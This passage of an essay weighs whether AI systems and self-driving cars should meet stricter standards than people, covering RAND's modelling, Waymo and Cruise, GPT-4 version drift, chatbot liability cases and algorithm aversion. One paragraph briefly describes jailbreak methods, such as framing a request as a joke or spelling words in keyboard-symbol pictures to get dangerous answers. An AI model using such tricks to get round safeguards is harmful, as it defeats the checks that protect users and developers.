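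deaths without self-driving cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in the death rate.

Suppose there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without self-driving cars. If self-driving cars drive 10% of the miles and are 10% safer, they save 400 lives a year. If they drive 80% of the miles and are 90% safer, they save 28,800. Most of the benefit therefore comes late, and starting early matters mainly because the larger savings then arrive sooner.

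RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Early sale | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

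In the early-sale scenario, autonomous cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Selling them early saved more lives over the long term than waiting did in every combination of conditions. It also saved more lives over the short term in nearly all of them, according to a finding quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

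As Kalra and Groves say, these results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that cars improve much faster once they are widely used. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if cars improved quickly without wide use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

Waymo's record suggests that a strict standard need not delay driverless cars by 20 years. Its cars had a much lower crash rate than human drivers after 127 million driverless miles, which is about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year. However, they were operating as taxis in cities that Waymo had mapped, which is easier than driving anywhere a buyer might want to go.

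Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when she did this research. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the research.

The argument also depends on knowing how safe the cars are. Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to determine this before the cars were in wide use. People who want a stricter standard for machines are often concerned about this kind of uncertainty, and they give several reasons why a machine's past record may be a poor predictor of its future performance.

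### Updates

A person's record builds up over a career, but a program's record applies only to the version tested. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model might not have become less able, because it had mostly switched from answering "prime" to "not prime" whatever the number. Either way, anyone relying on its answers would have had a problem.

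Throwing away the old record at each update would be too strict, since most updates probably change little. Suppose a program has an error rate of 0.1%, and one update in 20 introduces a fault that raises it to 2%. Just after an update, the expected error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%, twice the old figure. If the hospital then tests the new version on 150 cases and finds no errors, the chance that it has the fault drops from 5% to about 0.3%, because a faulty version would pass only 5% of the time and a sound one 86%. The test works only if the 150 cases include the kind that the fault affects, and the school bus recall shows how hard that can be to arrange.

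People's performance changes too, without a new version number to mark it. A surgeon may be ill, drinking or grieving, and her colleagues may not find out for months. A hospital can't rerun last year's operations to see whether she is still as good, but it can test a new version of a program on thousands of old cases overnight and, if the supplier allows it, keep the old version until the new one passes.

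The objection is therefore weak against a program that the user can freeze and retest, but much stronger against a chatbot that the developer alters at will, because a record of "the chatbot" then covers several different systems.

### People looking for failures

Performance in ordinary use is weak evidence of performance when somebody is trying to cause an error. Rabanser and colleagues measured how well agents handle natural variation and accidental faults but deliberately left out attacks, so a high score on their measures is no evidence of resistance to fraud.

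Suppose a program wrongly approves 1% of fraudulent refund requests. A fraudster who tries 200 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If that wording works reliably, he can use it in every shop that runs the same program, so the 1% error rate, though accurate for ordinary fraud, doesn't apply to him.

Some attacks on AI exploit weaknesses that people don't have. Pritchard describes image-recognition systems that gave a completely different answer when somebody altered a picture in ways the human eye can't detect. Schneier and Sanders note that some of the best ways to make a language model disobey its developer resemble confidence tricks, such as claiming that a request is a joke. But one group of researchers got language models to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of keyboard symbols,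 which would not persuade a person to help.

On the other hand, people fall for tricks that would not work on a simple program. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup confirmed that an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI fakes of his colleagues. Baier remarks that trust always invites confidence tricksters. A fraudster could also phone 200 shops, and if each clerk had a 1% chance of being fooled, he would have the same 87% chance of fooling at least one.

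A fraudster who finds a gullible clerk has got past one person, who may be more careful tomorrow, but a wording that gets past the program will keep working everywhere until somebody notices and fixes the program. The shops can make such a wording harder to find by limiting attempts. With five tries instead of 200, the fraudster's chance of finding one is about 5%. A record from ordinary use is therefore least informative when strangers can try as often as they like. Attacks are a much smaller concern for a program that reads a hospital's own scans.

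### Somebody to hold responsible

A careless pharmacist can apologise, lose her job or be taken to court, but a program can't. Ryan describes a view on which trusting someone involves expecting them to do what they ought to, so it must make sense to blame them if they don't. He concludes that AI does not meet this condition, but that the companies that make and use it remain responsible.

A Canadian case supports the second point. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for what the chatbot said, in effect treating it as "a separate legal entity". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything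 on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, and a better-prepared company might do better. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned its users about errors.

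Responsibility can also be shared. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance software, and the driver two-thirds. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

Liability serves some of the same purposes as blame, because it compensates victims and gives companies a reason to fix faults. But the incentive is weak if each victim loses so little that few claim. If a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers who each lose $650, and ten of them claim, the company pays $6,500 for $650,000 of harm.

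Blame is a limited safeguard against human error too, because it may deter carelessness but probably not slips, which nobody chooses to make. A common solution is to make a named person answer for the AI's work, as judges did when they fined lawyers for citations that a chatbot had invented. This is fair when the person could easily have checked, but much less fair when they have to approve thousands of nearly perfect documents, because people often miss rare errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

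### Reactions to a machine's errors

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. In some of the experiments, participants received data from business school applications and forecast how well each student had done. Some first saw forecasts from a statistical model, some from a person, some from both and some from neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

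It can be reasonable to give up on a machine after one error. Suppose a new program is equally likely to be a good one that errs 1% of the time or a bad one that errs 20% of the time. If it gets the first case wrong, the chance that it is the bad one rises to 95% (0.20/0.21). But this reasoning didn't apply to the participants who had seen the model do better than the person, and giving up on the model was likely to cost them money.

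Later experiments have complicated the result:

- The same researchers found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.
- Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm and not a person. The preference was weaker in experts, and in people choosing between the algorithm and their own judgement.
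- Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but differently once they had seen them err. The difference disappeared when the adviser visibly learned.

Dietvorst's participants could see how wrong each forecast had been, and seeing a machine's errors can lead people to rely on it too little. Chatbot users often get no such feedback and can rely on the machine too much. The lack of feedback may be why lawyers kept filing invented cases and why raters assisted by Claude Sonnet accepted so many of its wrong answers.

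Surveys find that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of risk. The answers implied that the cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable, and half the respondents hoped for about a hundredth of today's risk. Waymo may already meet the first standard in the cities where it operates. By the crash rates described earlier, its cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers for crashes that injure someone, but only about three times as safe for the broader set of crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted.

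### What people should accept

A survey can show what people will tolerate, but not whether their standards are justified. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) attribute the extreme safety demands people place on self-driving cars partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

Most drivers may be right to believe they are safer than average, because a few very dangerous drivers can raise the average risk. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 have half the average risk of a crash, and the other ten have 5.5 times the average. If all of them switch to a car that is 10% safer than average, total crashes fall by 10%. But the risk for each of the 90 careful drivers rises from 0.5 to 0.9 times the average, an increase of 80%. They would be sensible to refuse the car, at least if they ignore the danger from the other ten. If only the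 ten dangerous drivers switch, total crashes fall by 46%.

A government that follows Kalra and Groves could allow self-driving cars early and encourage the worst drivers to use them first. It would have no good reason to make everyone wait until the cars suit its best drivers.

The objections about updates, attackers and accountability mostly support requiring stronger evidence that machines are safe, rather than requiring machines to be safer. A regulator can accept a self-driving car that is 10% safer than human drivers and still insist on strong evidence that it is, including tests of each major update. Some industries do set a much stricter safety standard, such as the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. Such a standard makes sense if engineers can meet it at a reasonable cost. If they can't, it may push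 people towards something more dangerous. For example, an airline passenger who switches to driving because safer planes make flying more expensive will usually face a higher risk.

Public opinion still matters to a regulator who thinks it is mistaken. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would, and she thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business the following year. Part of the regulator's complaint was that people at Cruise had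 not at first told it about the dragging.
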